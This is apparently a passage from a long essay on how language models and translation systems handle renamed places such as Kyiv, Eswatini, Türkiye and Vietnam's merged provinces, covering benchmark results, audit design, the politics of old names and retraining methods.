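Most large English-language newspapers would have written Kyiv in both translations. Amazon, ModernMT and PROMT seem to have carried the source language's form over into English. Their training text probably made this more likely, because older English translations of Russian documents use Kiev for Киев.

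This very small test used one sentence and apparently one attempt per engine. Nobody seems to have repeated it, so it is unclear how many engines still write Kiev. Most have probably improved, given how much English text since 2022 uses Kyiv, but translation from Russian may have improved less.

Outdated names also appeared in other languages. Latvia's language authorities decided on 9 March 2022 to stop using Russian-based names for Ukrainian cities. Two days later Tilde, a language technology company in Riga, released systems that translate between Ukrainian and the Baltic languages. Their training text could hardly have reflected the decision. In *From Zero to Production*, Bergmanis and Pinnis (2022) give a Lithuanian example in which the system wrote the Russian-based Lvovas for Lviv even after they supplied a glossary with the preferred form, because their method let the model override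 the glossary.

### A test of 67 models on Vietnam's new provinces

On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged 52 of its 63 provinces into 23 new ones and left the other 11 unchanged. Bình Dương province, for example, became part of Ho Chi Minh City. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) used the reform to test whether models that know about a change apply it. The reform changed boundaries as well as names, so the results apply only partly to a country that changes its name but keeps its territory.

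The main questions asked which province a ward (the smallest administrative unit) is in, and gave the ward's old district and province. Each question came in three versions: one with no date, one beginning "as of" a month after the reform, and one that mentioned the 2025 reorganization. A model passed the test for knowledge of the reform if it gave only the new province in at least half of its answers to the third version. At least 20 of the 67 models passed.

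Fourteen of those 20 models gave only the new province in at most 11 per cent of their answers to the undated questions. Meta's Muse-Glimmer did best, at 55 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 52 per cent. Most models did much better when the question included a date, and six then gave only the new province every time. But Claude Haiku 5.5 reached only 20 per cent with a date, compared with 78 per cent when the question mentioned the reorganization.

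Hossain and colleagues had found a similar preference for old facts in the probabilities that small base models assign. Phan and Nguyen found it in the written answers of much newer, post-trained models, including most of those that knew about the reform. One likely reason is that the reform was recent, so most of the text about the provinces predated it. Phan and Nguyen's finding is therefore a better guide to how the next generation of models will treat Naoero than to how current models treat Kyiv.

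### How the wording of a request changes the name

Phan and Nguyen tested whether the models were just copying old names from the question. They removed the old province and left only the ward and district. The models still usually answered with the old province, so they were recalling it.

Including the old province's name in the question even seemed to help some models. Opus 5.5 gave only the old province in 6 per cent of its answers when the question included that name, compared with at least 85 per cent when it did not. The name of an abolished province may have cued the model's information about the reform. Similarly, a user who writes "Swaziland" might be more likely to hear about the change to Eswatini than one who describes the country without naming it, though nobody has tested this.

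A new name in the question can also change the answer. When asked about wards by their current names, Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 put the new province first in 85 to 93 per cent of answers. These models seem to treat an old address as a question about the old provinces. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, however, still gave the old province for 82 per cent of the ward names that had also existed before the reform.

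The position of the date in the prompt also affects which name a model gives. Many chatbot developers put today's date in the system prompt, but even with the date there, ten of the 12 models that answered without reasoning first gave only the old province in 68 to 100 per cent of their answers. Putting "as of" and the date in the question worked better for all eight models that Phan and Nguyen compared directly. When models could reason first, seven of eight stopped giving the old province alone. Models may not apply the date in the system prompt to the question.

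Models usually gave the old name when the question was set before the change. When it began "as of January 2025", before the reform, nine of 11 models correctly gave only the old province in at least 88 per cent of answers. GPT-6-Luna and Tencent's HY4 did so in only about 45 per cent, so a model that has learned a new name can apply it too early.

### The language of the request

Intento's result from Russian suggests that the language of a source text can affect which English name a system produces. The language of a user's question probably matters too, since a model learns each language's names mostly from text in that language. Many Dutch and German publications switched from Kiev or Kiew late or not at all, so a model that writes Kyiv in English may well write Kiew in German.

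Research on other subjects supports this only indirectly. *Same question, different history* (2026) cites several studies in which models gave inconsistent factual answers across languages. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), switching from English to Chinese moved all 11 models' scores on China's claims in the South China Sea in the same direction.

A model adapted for a country's users may not follow that country's position in every language. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) found that a Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least when the prompts were in Russian. The paper measured political positions, and a model could express a pro-Ukrainian position and still write "Kiev".

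### When the prompt announces a renaming

If a model has never learned a new name, a user can tell it. Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, tested whether models apply this kind of information. They told a model to forget everything it knew about geography, and told it that, for example, the capital of Egypt "was just renamed from Cairo to Beirut". They then asked, in two separate yes-or-no questions, whether the capital was named Beirut and whether it was named Cairo. The test had 741 such pairs, and the model scored a point only if it answered both questions in a pair correctly, so guessing would give 25 per cent.

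The models scored almost perfectly when the prompt contained nothing else. The researchers then added between one and five unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. With one added sentence, Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion weights) got 49 per cent of the pairs right and Meta's Llama 2 (13 billion) got 35 per cent. The researchers picked these conditions because they gave scores close to 50 per cent, so the figures are not averages.

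Lepori and colleagues explain this as a race between two processes. As text passes through a model's layers, the model gradually adds the new information about the capital to its internal representation of "Egypt". Meanwhile, it uses that representation to process the question, mainly in the middle layers. If the update comes too late, the model uses the old representation and answers Cairo.

The researchers tested the explanation by copying the representation of "Egypt" from a later layer back into an earlier one, so that the updated version was available in time. This raised accuracy. They searched for the best pair of layers for each question, which makes the improvement look larger, but random changes helped far less even with many attempts.

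The test was deliberately artificial. Beirut is already the capital of Lebanon, so the models had to override two familiar facts at once, whereas "Naoero" has no competing meaning. Both models are also old by 2026 standards.

The nearest evidence for newer models comes from another part of *ViAdminShift*, in which 12 models answered questions using prompts that included passages about the provinces. Seven small models, with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, lacked information about the reform. Given only an up-to-date passage, they answered correctly 71 to 98 per cent of the time. When the prompt also contained a passage from before the reform, 14 to 30 per cent of their answers were out of date, and labelling the passages with their dates barely reduced this. The other five models gave outdated answers at most 5 per cent of the time.

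Newer models therefore seem much better at using a change that the prompt describes, but the five had already learned about the reform. No test here measured how well a large current model applies a renaming that is entirely new to it, as happens when a model with a 2025 cutoff reads about Naoero.

The way a source is written also matters. The small models' share of outdated answers rose to between 32 and 62 per cent when the new passage was a Wikipedia excerpt and the old one was a short text the researchers had generated from official tables. The generated texts probably stated the facts more directly. A model may sometimes use the name that an old document states plainly rather than the one a newer document mentions in passing.

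### Adding up the spellings

A tester with access to a model's probabilities has to decide which strings count as the new name. Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023) faced a similar problem in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, a study of which countries models mention too rarely. They gave models openings such as "I live in" and compared the probability of each of 127 countries with its share of the world's English speakers. They added up the probabilities of all of a country's names, because counting only one name for a country such as the UK would have made it seem less likely than it was.

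Eswatini was one of five countries to which every model gave less than a third of the expected probability. If the researchers' list of alternative names included Swaziland, the renaming cannot explain the low probability. The researchers found that the models' probabilities closely matched how often each country appeared in the training text, so a lack of text about Eswatini is a likelier cause.

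For a renaming, adding all the names together would hide the result. The tester should add up the spellings of the new name and of the old name separately. If $A_{\text{new}}$ and $A_{\text{old}}$ are the two sets of spellings and $c$ is the text so far, then

$$P_{\text{new}} = \sum_{a \in A_{\text{new}}} P(a \mid c), \qquad P_{\text{old}} = \sum_{a \in A_{\text{old}}} P(a \mid c)$$

and the new name's share is

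$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}}{P_{\text{new}} + P_{\text{old}}}$$

Dividing by the combined probability of the old and new names matters because an opening such as "I live in" can continue with many things that are not countries. If Turkey has a probability of 0.04, Türkiye 0.03 and Turkiye 0.02, the new name's share is (0.03 + 0.02) / 0.09, or about 56 per cent.

The probability a model assigns to "Turkey" already includes that of "Turkey (Türkiye)", which begins with the same word, so adding the two would count the longer string twice. It is better to subtract the longer string's probability and report it separately as a use of both names.

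The same separation applies when a program counts names in written answers. Hossain and colleagues ignored capital letters, accents and punctuation, and accepted any alias that Wikidata listed for a person. This works for office-holders because the old and new ones are different people. But Kiev and Kyiv are names for the same city, so accepting any of its aliases could count both names as "new".

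### How to audit a system

An audit should cover places whose names changed in different ways, such as the six main cases here, and places whose names did not change, such as Warsaw and Greece. The unchanged places show whether a prompt makes a model invent changes. In *ViAdminShift*, adding a date lowered the accuracy of Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 by about 20 percentage points on wards whose province had not changed, because the models moved some of these wards to a neighbouring province.

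Each language needs its own list of accepted names, and someone who knows the language should check it. Bergmanis and Pinnis's table gives Odessa as the new English form and Odesa as the obsolete one, which is the reverse of what Ukraine asks for. In Latvian, the new name for Kyiv, Kijiva, differs from the old one, Kijeva, by one letter, so a program that allows small spelling mistakes would treat them as the same.

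Grammar can also distort the scores. *Killing Two Flies with One Stone* (Ármannsson, Hafsteinsson and colleagues, 2024) tested translation into Icelandic with 52 place names that have well-established Icelandic forms, most of them in four grammatical cases. The best system scored 47 per cent. A system had to get both the name and its ending right, so a low score does not necessarily mean that it used the wrong name. An audit of renamings should score the name and the ending separately.

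For Kyiv, the requests might be these. The first three follow the three-question test described earlier.

| Request | What it tests |
|---|---|
| "What is the official English spelling of the name of Ukraine's capital?" | Whether the model knows the new name |
| "Write a paragraph about museums in Ukraine's capital." | Which name it uses by default |
| The same request with "in December 2026" added | The effect of a date |
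| "Write a paragraph about museums in Kiev." | The effect of the user's own wording |
| "Write a paragraph about Ukraine's capital in 1943." | The effect of a historical setting |
| "Summarize this article and include one direct quotation", with a 2015 article that uses Kiev | Whether the model keeps Kiev in the quotation, and what it writes elsewhere |
| "Translate this into English", with a sentence about current events in Russian and then in Ukrainian | The effect of the source language |

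If the audit also asks a model to choose between a sentence with Kyiv and one with Kiev, it should present the pair in both orders. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) did this to measure any preference for the first or second position.

One answer to each request is not enough to show which names a model uses, because its answers can vary. Makhortykh, Sydorova, Baghumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic lies*, found substantial variation in three chatbots' answers about the war in Ukraine. Phan and Nguyen asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same 80 undated questions three times, and its answers fell into the same category all three times for only 56 per cent of the questions. Even 20 answers leave some doubt, because a model that uses the new name one time in seven would still give the old name 20 times in a row about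 5 per cent of the time.

Spreading those 20 answers over several wordings is better than repeating one. Schwöbel and colleagues used 955 versions of their opening and found that the size of the effect varied with the wording. In *ViAdminShift*, even the uninformative system prompt "you are a helpful assistant" changed some results by up to 45 percentage points. Testers should therefore record the system prompt and whether the model reasoned before answering. They should also check whether the software adds a date automatically. Muse-Glimmer's standard template includes one, and without it the model's score on the undated questions fell from 55 to 9 per cent.

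The audit should then report two main scores. The knowledge score is the share of places for which the model gives the new name when asked for the official one. The use score is the share of ordinary, undated answers that use the new name, counting only places whose new name the model knows. The audit should report the scores separately because a model that knows every new name but never uses one would get the same average as a model that knows half of them and uses those half the time.

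Answers that contain both names need their own category, with a note of which comes first. In 70 per cent of its answers to the undated questions, Fable 5.1 gave the old province and then mentioned the change. These answers are all wrong under a strict count and all right under one that accepts any mention of the new name. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) reproduces a list of cities in which a model used "Benares" as a heading and then explained that the city is Varanasi. A reader would learn the current name from that entry, but a program that copies only the headings would pick up "Benares".

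## Whether using the old name is an error, a convention or a political stance

Counting how often a model writes "Kiev" doesn't establish whether using that name is a fault. Critics of old place names say that the model has its facts wrong or that it has taken a side. Defenders usually reply that the old name is the normal word. Each of these three claims is true of only some names.

### Using a name and making a claim about it

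"Kiev is the capital of Ukraine" is true because the name refers to the right city. "The country's official name is Swaziland" is false because it is about the name itself, and the official name has been Eswatini since 2018. Philosophers call this the difference between using a word and mentioning it.

An old place name still refers to the place for as long as people understand it, because reference does not depend on official approval. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in the 1970s that a name refers to a place because speakers have passed it on in a chain that leads back to the place. "Swaziland borders Mozambique" is still true, even though the country was renamed Eswatini in 2018.

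Using an old place name does not usually make a sentence false, so it is usually wrong to call the name inaccurate in that sense. It is also wrong to call it dishonest, because lying normally means stating something one believes to be untrue, and a model that writes "Kiev has a large metro system" is stating something true.

An outdated name can mislead even in a true sentence. If a student asks for a list of the countries in southern Africa and the list includes Swaziland, every entry refers to a real country, but the student will reasonably conclude that Swaziland is the current name. The philosopher Paul Grice called this kind of suggestion an implicature, meaning something a listener infers from a speaker's choice to say one thing rather than another in a particular setting. How much the listener infers depends on that setting. Using "Kiev" on a map, in an address form or in a letter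 to an embassy implies much more about the official spelling than using it in a travel article, where it implies very little.

Some errors that people group with old names are false claims. In *Why AI believes Crimea is Russian*, an opinion article in the Kyiv Independent, Ivan Dobrovolsky describes asking Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini for a map of Europe. All three showed Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014, as part of Russia. He traces this to Natural Earth, a free and widely used map database that lists Russia as Crimea's sovereign. Natural Earth's policy is to show who controls a territory in practice, but someone looking at the finished map can't tell that from the colours. Most governments reject the annexation, so the map makes a disputed claim about ownership. A model could draw that map and still label Ukraine's capital "Kyiv", or write "Kiev" while correctly explaining Crimea's legal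 status.

### The old name as a knowledge error

The simplest explanation for a model's use of an old name is that the model is out of date. It learned the name from text that was correct at the time, and it would use the new one if its data were current. This explanation avoids attributing political motives to a program, and it suggests newer training text as a remedy. It fits some cases exactly. If a model's training text ended in 2025 and it gives Nauru as the country's official name, it has made the same kind of mistake as a model that names a former president as the current one.

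But newer data would often leave the old name in place, because a model can use it without lacking any information. In Phan and Nguyen's test, most of the models that had information about Vietnam's new provinces still gave the old ones when the question had no date. And a model with fully up-to-date information from AP's reports would write Turkey, because AP does.

One can still call the old name an error on the basis of usage rather than knowledge. Nearly all large English-language newspapers now write Kyiv, so a news summary that uses Kiev departs from standard spelling, much as "to-day" would. That seems right for English. An editor would change the word before publication, though few would print a correction if they missed it, whereas they would for a wrong date or death toll. Whether a name is an error in this sense also depends on the language, and Kiew is not yet one in German.

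### The old name as a convention

VRT, the Flemish public broadcaster, defended its use of the name Kiev in February 2022, four days after the invasion began, according to EUfactcheck's *#KyivnotKiev*, an article by journalism students in Antwerp. Jan Balliauw, VRT's expert on eastern Europe, argued that several languages had shaped the word Kiev over time. He said it was related to the Russian form but not identical to it, and that the Russian form was itself centuries old. Geertje Slangen, VRT's language adviser, said the broadcaster followed the Dutch Language Union and that Kiev was the Dutch name for the city, just as Berlijn is for Berlin. She added that the Dutch pronunciation differs from both the Ukrainian and the Russian.

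The argument from age is weak, because Kiev became established in Dutch only in the Soviet period. Dutch writers normally used Kiew from 1660 to 1950, as the linguist Nicoline van der Sijs points out in *Kiev of Kyjiv*, an article in the Dutch language magazine Onze Taal. She also describes how VRT and the Dutch broadcaster NOS chose names from 2014 until March 2022. They used Russian names for mainly Russian-speaking cities in the east and Ukrainian names for mainly Ukrainian-speaking cities, so they wrote Odessa but Lviv. This rule rested on a judgement about who lived in each city, not on whether a name was an established Dutch word. That judgement is hard to call purely linguistic in a war partly about the standing of Russian speakers.

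The argument from usage is stronger. Most Dutch speakers in 2022 knew the city as Kiev, and a broadcaster such as VRT has good reason to use words its audience knows. In *Why I Will Never Again Refer to the Ukrainian Capital City as Kiev*, the linguist Marten van der Meulen (2022) replied that language advisers appeal to usage only when it suits them. For example, they recommend "heel mooi" for "very beautiful", although most Dutch speakers say "hele mooie". He also thought it absurd to suppose that readers would not recognize Kyiv in a news report. Both replies have some force. They show that VRT applied its principle inconsistently, but it could still be right about Kiev.

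Slovak offers a better example of a convention, because so many writers share it. Rabina (2024), in *Kyjev or Kyjiv*, counted articles and broadcasts in all Slovak media over the first 500 days of the full-scale war:

| City | Items with the older Slovak name | Items with the Ukrainian-based name | Share of the Ukrainian-based name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyiv | 92,704 (Kyjev) | 8,734 (Kyjiv) | 9% |
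| Kharkiv | 13,742 (Charkov) | 1,643 (Charkiv) | 11% |
| Lviv | 6,463 (Ľvov) | 1,505 (Ľviv) | 19% |

The last figure is too high, because the count included Hungarian-language articles and English passages that used Ľviv or Lviv. Rabina examined three newspaper publishers separately, and only the publisher of the daily Denník N mainly used the Ukrainian-based forms.

Slovak linguists disagreed about whether to change the Slovak name for Kyiv from Kyjev to Kyjiv. The linguist Jarošová told Denník N that Kyjev was an old Slovak word and that people had noticed its association with Russian only since the invasion. Svitlana Pachomovová, who was born in the Ukrainian city of Uzhhorod, answered that language standards change at certain moments in history. The national linguistics institute still recommended Kyjev. One reader asked the institute why newspapers that wrote Kyjiv did not also write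 Wien instead of Viedeň, the Slovak name for Vienna.

Van der Meulen replies that nobody has asked Dutch speakers to replace Parijs with Paris, whereas Ukraine has asked them to stop using Kiev. The request distinguishes the two cases, but whether people must always grant such requests is still a political question.

### The old name as a political stance

The weekly De Groene Amsterdammer made the strongest version of that argument when it switched to Kyiv in October 2022. It accepted that Kiev was the better-known spelling in Dutch, but held that a publication that deliberately kept Kiev, or merely put off the decision, was making an implicitly pro-Kremlin choice. Earlier that year the Gazet van Antwerpen, a regional newspaper in Flanders, had given a milder reason for its own switch. It called the change a humanitarian statement of solidarity with Ukrainians, including the refugees living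 in Antwerp, and denied that it was simply doing what the Ukrainian government asked. It printed its explanation in both Ukrainian and Dutch.

De Groene argues that once a war has made a choice visible, nobody can avoid choosing. Before 2014, a Dutch editor who wrote Kiev probably never considered an alternative. By late 2022 every editor had heard of the request to change the spelling, and keeping the old one meant refusing. The Ukrainian foreign ministry says that Soviet-era names are "particularly painful and unacceptable" to Ukrainians during the invasion. On this view, an editor who knows that and keeps the old name has decided that something else matters more than the Ukrainian objection.

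Opponents of the spelling "Kyiv" often agree with its supporters that the choice is political, and disagree only about which spelling is politically loaded. *War of words*, a 2022 opinion article in Asia Times, describes the switch from "Kiev" to "Kyiv" as driven more by politics and nationalism than by linguistics, and mocks the people who adopted it.

There are two good objections to De Groene. The first is that people who keep the old name often have other reasons. The British journalist Ed West wrote in March 2022 that he would never accept the name Kyiv, although he supported Ukraine. *#KyivNotKiev* (Barnett, 2024), a student dissertation at Newcastle University, reports that West wanted to preserve an English name he considered two centuries old, and thought the new one was an "empty gesture of solidarity". The second is that not every Ukrainian family objects to the old name. A Belgian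 student whose grandmother and aunt had fled Ukraine told EUfactcheck that he did not mind the Dutch forms, and a woman with relatives from Kharkiv said that they had more urgent concerns. Two interviews show only that opinions vary, but they make it harder to assume that the old name always offends.

The other objection is to van der Meulen's claim that language is never neutral. If every name is a stance, then Kyiv is one too, and being a stance is no reason to avoid Kiev. The argument needs a further premise, such as that a country under attack has a special claim to be called what it wishes. De Volkskrant gave one when it switched, saying that a country that chooses freedom after oppression deserves support in using its own names. That premise is reasonable, but it is a moral judgement about Ukraine and does not follow from any general fact about language.

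### How a name can signal allegiance without intent

Names for the same thing can differ in what they convey. The logician Gottlob Frege observed that someone who calls a dog a "cur" expresses contempt for it, but that this does not affect whether the statement is true. Kiev and Kyiv may differ in a similar way, although "cur" is contemptuous for every competent English speaker and Kiev carries an association only for some readers.

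Grice's work suggests why the speaker's intention may not matter. He distinguished what a person means by saying something from what a sign means, as certain spots mean measles. An accent is a sign of the second kind, because it reveals where someone grew up whether or not they want it to. Similarly, if people who favour Russia write Kiev more often than others do, the spelling is some evidence of a writer's views even when the writer chose it out of habit.

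Critical toponymy, a branch of geography that treats the naming of places as an exercise of power, studies how such associations arise. In *Toward a Critical Toponymy Framework for Named Entity Recognition*, Brunila, LaViolette and colleagues (2023) review earlier work and report that geographers once collected and classified place names much as botanists collect plants, but have turned to the politics of naming since the 1980s. Colonial powers renamed cities after their own heroes, and many countries restored older names soon after independence.

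Bikelienė applies to Kyiv an existing framework that sorts renamings by their political setting, who carries them out, and their purpose. She classes the change to Kyiv as an attempt to restore a historical name and remove traces of Soviet rule. The Dutch history fits this account. Kiev became the normal Dutch spelling while Moscow governed the city, so writers who use it today are following a convention that resulted from that rule, usually without knowing it.

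A name's origin does not settle what it means now, however. Van der Meulen himself notes that Dutch and English speakers use the French name Florence for an Italian city. France occupied Florence under Napoleon, and no one thinks that using the name endorses the occupation. The name Kiev owes its present significance more to the war and Ukraine's request than to its Russian derivation. In an NPR story that Michigan Public carried in January 2022, a Ukrainian-born scholar likewise says that most Ukrainians accept the Polish name Kijów.

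Brunila and colleagues point out that nearly all studies in critical toponymy concern mayors, governments and property developers, while few examine the people who use names every day. Their own study looked at 47,440 Airbnb listings in New York. Hosts in central neighbourhoods mentioned the neighbourhood's name much more often than hosts on the edge of the city. Together, the listings ranked the neighbourhoods, though no host was trying to do so. The gap in research matters for language models because they learn from text of this kind, in which a social pattern can be clear even though no single writer intended it.

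### Whether the spelling predicts a writer's views

Nobody appears to have measured whether writing Kiev or Kyiv predicts someone's views on Russia and Ukraine. Bikelienė says the choice can show a pro-Russian or pro-Ukrainian identity, but she did not sort her recordings by the outlet's politics and recommends that later researchers do. She also accepts that a speaker who says Kiev may only be following habit. In one of her examples, a 2023 broadcast by the Turkish channel TRT World used both spellings. *An Analysis of Twitter Discourse on the War Between Russia and Ukraine* (2023) lists hashtags that mark a tweet as supporting one side, such as #StandWithUkraine and #IStandWithPutin, but neither side's list includes a spelling of the city's name.

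Barnett's dissertation comes closest, though it concerns pronunciation. She listened to 234 mentions of the city by 91 British politicians in Parliament between 2017 and 2023, and classed each mention as the older two-syllable form ("kee-yev") or the newer one-syllable form ("keev"). She classed each speaker as left-wing or right-wing by party. Politicians used the older form in all 49 mentions before the invasion. Over the whole period, right-wing politicians used the newer form in 58 per cent of their mentions and left-wing politicians in 57 per cent.

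Barnett concludes that political identity made no difference, probably because nearly all the politicians supported Ukraine. This is sensible, but her results don't rule out a large difference. Her statistical model's margin of error allows right-wing speakers' odds of using the newer form to be anywhere from about a sixth of left-wing speakers' odds to five times as high. More importantly, a proper test would compare people who support Ukraine with people who support Russia, rather than left with right, and Parliament had too few supporters of Russia.

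Individual speakers also changed their pronunciation within days. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, used the older pronunciation of Kyiv when he told Parliament about his visit to President Zelensky in February 2022, and the newer one soon afterwards. His use of the older pronunciation is not evidence that he supported Russia at the time.

How people say or write a place name can predict their political allegiance in other settings. Barnett modelled her work on a study by Hall-Lew, Coppock and Starr (2010), who found that Republicans in the US House of Representatives tended to say "Iraq" with the vowel of "cat", and Democrats with the vowel of "father". Barnett also cites research on Russian, where the choice between two prepositions before "Ukraine" had come to distinguish nationalist from anti-nationalist writing. A similar pattern for the use of "Kiev" is therefore plausible, at least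 in English since 2022.

Even a strong pattern would not justify conclusions about individual writers. Suppose that 5 per cent of English-language writers favour Russia, that 60 per cent of them write Kiev, and that 10 per cent of everyone else does so out of habit (the figures are invented). Then the share of Kiev-writers who favour Russia is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.60}{0.05 \times 0.60 + 0.95 \times 0.10} = \frac{0.030}{0.125} = 24\%$$

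People who write Kiev are nearly five times as likely to hold a pro-Russian view, but three quarters of them do not. In Slovak, where most of the press writes Kyjev, using the older name would be almost no evidence of such a view.

### Whether a model can take a stance

If taking a political stance requires intending to support one side, a model that writes "Kiev" because the name was common in its training text is not taking one. The spelling is also poor evidence that the model has a hidden political view. A reader might wonder about the politics of a newspaper columnist who writes "Kiev", but the model's spelling is much more likely to be due to the age of its training text.

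An old name may have the same effect on readers whatever caused the model to use it. A Ukrainian who asks a chatbot about hotels in Kyiv and gets an answer about Kiev may feel slighted, and someone learning English may copy the spelling. These effects are reasons to change the default, whether or not a program can have political opinions.

Dobrovolsky argues that AI companies are responsible for what they leave in their training text. By his count, about 2.6 per cent of the documents mentioning Crimea in C4, Google's collection of web text, attach it to a Russian address, as in "Simferopol, Russian Federation". Only about 5 per cent of these came from Russian state media and related sites. The rest came from ordinary pages, including hotel listings, university registers and weather forecasts. Removing all the propaganda would therefore leave most of the Russian addresses in place. But 2.6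 per cent is a small share, and Dobrovolsky does not show that these documents cause the models' answers. The map database seems a better explanation for the maps.

De Groene's argument applies more easily to developers than to models. A developer that has never checked how its model spells a city has not meaningfully chosen the spelling. If De Groene's point about postponing applied here, every developer would hold a stance on thousands of places that nobody there had thought about. But once someone has reported the default and the developer could correct it without causing worse errors, leaving it alone is a decision, whether or not the company has published a rule on place names.

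Leaving an old name in place may still be a good decision. A developer that knowingly lets its model write Turkey has made the same choice as AP, for similar reasons. But if it knows the model gives Swaziland as a current official name and doesn't correct this, it is letting the model misinform people. A developer can also be responsible for a default without agreeing with what some readers take it to mean. A company can be careless about Kiev without being pro-Russian, and carelessness is usually the fairer criticism.

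Developers also have to account for several languages, unlike most newspaper editors. De Groene chose a spelling for one language and a fairly uniform readership, but the same model may answer in English, German and Slovak. If it had to drop the Russian-derived form in every language, its usage would differ from that of most Slovak newspapers.

### Whether following governments is neutral

A developer might try to avoid the problem by always using the name a country's government prefers. The Christian Science Monitor's *Kyiv, Odesa, and what's in a name* (2022) defends a similar principle for Ukraine, saying that the newspaper respects a sovereign country's choice. The newspaper adopted Kyiv in 2009, about ten years before most large English-language outlets, so its use of that spelling was not a response to war. In March 2022 it extended the rule to Odesa and other places.

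The principle is clear and spares editors from judging each government, but it lets whoever holds power choose the name. Myanmar's military junta changed the country's English name from Burma in 1989, a highly controversial change. The same concern made Allsop reluctant, in CJR, to help President Erdoğan by writing Türkiye. Mike Laws, a CJR copy editor, saw the opposite danger and told Allsop it "gets really tricky" when editors choose names according to how much they like a regime.

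Both concerns are justified, and the case of Türkiye shows why they are hard to reconcile. The request to use the new name served Erdoğan's nationalism, but he was not the first Turkish leader to object to the English name. Erdağ Göknar of Duke University told Allsop that nineteenth-century Western cartoonists drew the Ottoman Empire as a turkey in a fez, and that the media should consider this history. An editor who rejects the new name because of Erdoğan also disregards people who dislike the old one for unrelated reasons.

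A government's preference can also differ from its citizens'. Andrej Babiš disliked the name Czechia while he was the country's prime minister, and many people in North Macedonia still call it Macedonia. Respecting what people want to be called therefore does not always mean using the official name. In occupied territory the principle may give no answer, because two governments claim the right to choose. Ukraine calls Crimea the Autonomous Republic of Crimea and Russia calls it the Republic of Crimea, so a rule to follow the government must specify which one.

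Following common usage is not neutral, since it favours whichever name is already established. But naming policies are not necessarily equally political. AP's exception for Kyiv includes a political judgement, but AP states its reason, so readers can assess it. They cannot do this when a language model uses a name by default without explanation.

### How the answer differs by place

| Old name | A claim that would be false | Ordinary use of the name in English today |
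|---|---|---|
| Kiev | "Ukraine's official English spelling is Kiev" | Outdated spelling, with a political association for some readers |
| Turkey | "The UN calls the country Turkey in English" | Accepted convention |
| Macedonia | "The country's official name is Macedonia" | Outdated name for the state, but correct for the Greek region |
| Swaziland | "The country's official name is Swaziland" | Outdated name |
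| Czech Republic | "Czechia is not an official name" | Correct |

Kyiv is the only one of the five for which all three arguments have much force. Most models have had enough English text to learn the new spelling, and newspaper usage no longer supports the old one. A model that still writes Kiev when describing current events is out of date and will offend some readers, which is enough reason to correct it without making any claim about the model's politics. In Slovak and Flemish Dutch, convention is still a reasonable defence of the old name, though the political objection applies there too.

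Using the name "Turkey" is mainly a convention, but it can become political depending on the conversation. At a press conference in 2022, a reporter asked the Turkish foreign minister, Mevlüt Çavuşoğlu, when "Turkey" would stop blocking Sweden and Finland from joining NATO. "You mean Türkiye, right?" the minister replied, and the reporter agreed. The reporter had used the usual English name, but using it again right after the correction would have looked like a refusal to use the new one. A chatbot that keeps writing "Turkey" after a user has asked for "Türkiye" gives the same impression.

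Whether calling North Macedonia "Macedonia" is political depends on who is speaking and where. In an English travel article, the short name is probably a habit from before 2019. When President Siljanovska-Davkova used it in her oath of office, knowing what the treaty required, the Greek ambassador had good reason to take it as a political statement. A model's use of the name is much closer to the travel article's. Its developer should still choose the name carefully, because Greek readers may object to "Macedonia" and some Macedonians may object to "North Macedonia".

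"Swaziland" is the clearest case of an outdated name. No large group of English-language publications defends using it for the present-day country. A critic of the monarchy could keep it in protest, since the king imposed the new name without a vote, but readers would need to be told that this was the reason. "Czech Republic" is neither outdated nor a political statement. A developer who replaced it everywhere would be removing a name that the Czech government still uses.

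## Correcting the name through training

A developer who wants a model to write Eswatini by default can change the text it learns from, train it on sample answers, or alter the weights that most affect that fact. The correction works without any instruction in the prompt. People who use a closed model through an online service can't easily do any of this, as *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) points out. Most experiments with these methods again concern facts other than place names.

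### Training on newer text

The most direct method is to continue pretraining on pages from after the model's cutoff. Öncel and colleagues did this with six open models of 1 to 8 billion weights, then tested them on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions about the news. Five of the six improved on questions about events after their original cutoff, but the average gain was only 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models already trained on the most text relative to their size tended to gain the least.

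The averages combine gains and losses. On true-or-false questions about later events, the larger OLMo 2 model went from wrong to right on 25 per cent and from right to wrong on 13 per cent. Some of those changes are probably guesses, but a model can improve overall and still start getting wrong a name it used to get right.

Page quality mattered more than quantity. A set of 6 billion tokens from the highest-rated pages worked about as well as a broader set of 40 billion. However, the rating favours pages that help someone learn a topic, so it may exclude many short news reports, which make up most of the text about Naoero.

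*When to Review* (2026) compares two dated copies of Wikipedia sentence by sentence and builds training text from the passages that changed. If editors replaced Nauru with Naoero in many articles, the new name would be much more common in that text than in an ordinary web crawl.

Continued training also takes less computation than starting again. In *TiC-LM*, it was competitive with retraining from scratch every two years and used 2.6 times less computation. That result depended on mixing in older text, which reintroduces the old names.

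More text in the right language does not correct every habit. Babarytskyi and colleagues compared two models adapted to Ukrainian with the models they started from. They used 1,444 pairs of sentences, one standard and one not, and counted how often the model gave the standard sentence the higher probability. The cleaner comparison is between Google's Gemma 3, with 12 billion weights, and Lapa, which other developers made by training Gemma further on Ukrainian text:

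| Type of sentence | Gemma 3 | Lapa |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 100% | 100% |
| Phrases copied from Russian | 85.3% | 95.1% |
| Special form of a name for addressing someone | 26.7% | 56.0% |
| All 1,444 pairs | 80.1% | 88.9% |

The results for single phrases are more useful for place names, because they concern a choice between two competing wordings. For "to give an example", the multilingual models preferred the standard verb 36 per cent of the time and the Ukrainian-adapted models always did. For "to raise a question", the multilingual models preferred the standard verb only 16 per cent of the time and the adapted models only 25 per cent. The researchers attribute this to the non-standard version of the second phrase being normal even in Ukrainian journalism, so that additional Ukrainian text contains more of it. The figures are rough, because each phrase appeared in only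 four contexts and only three adapted models were compared with sixteen others.

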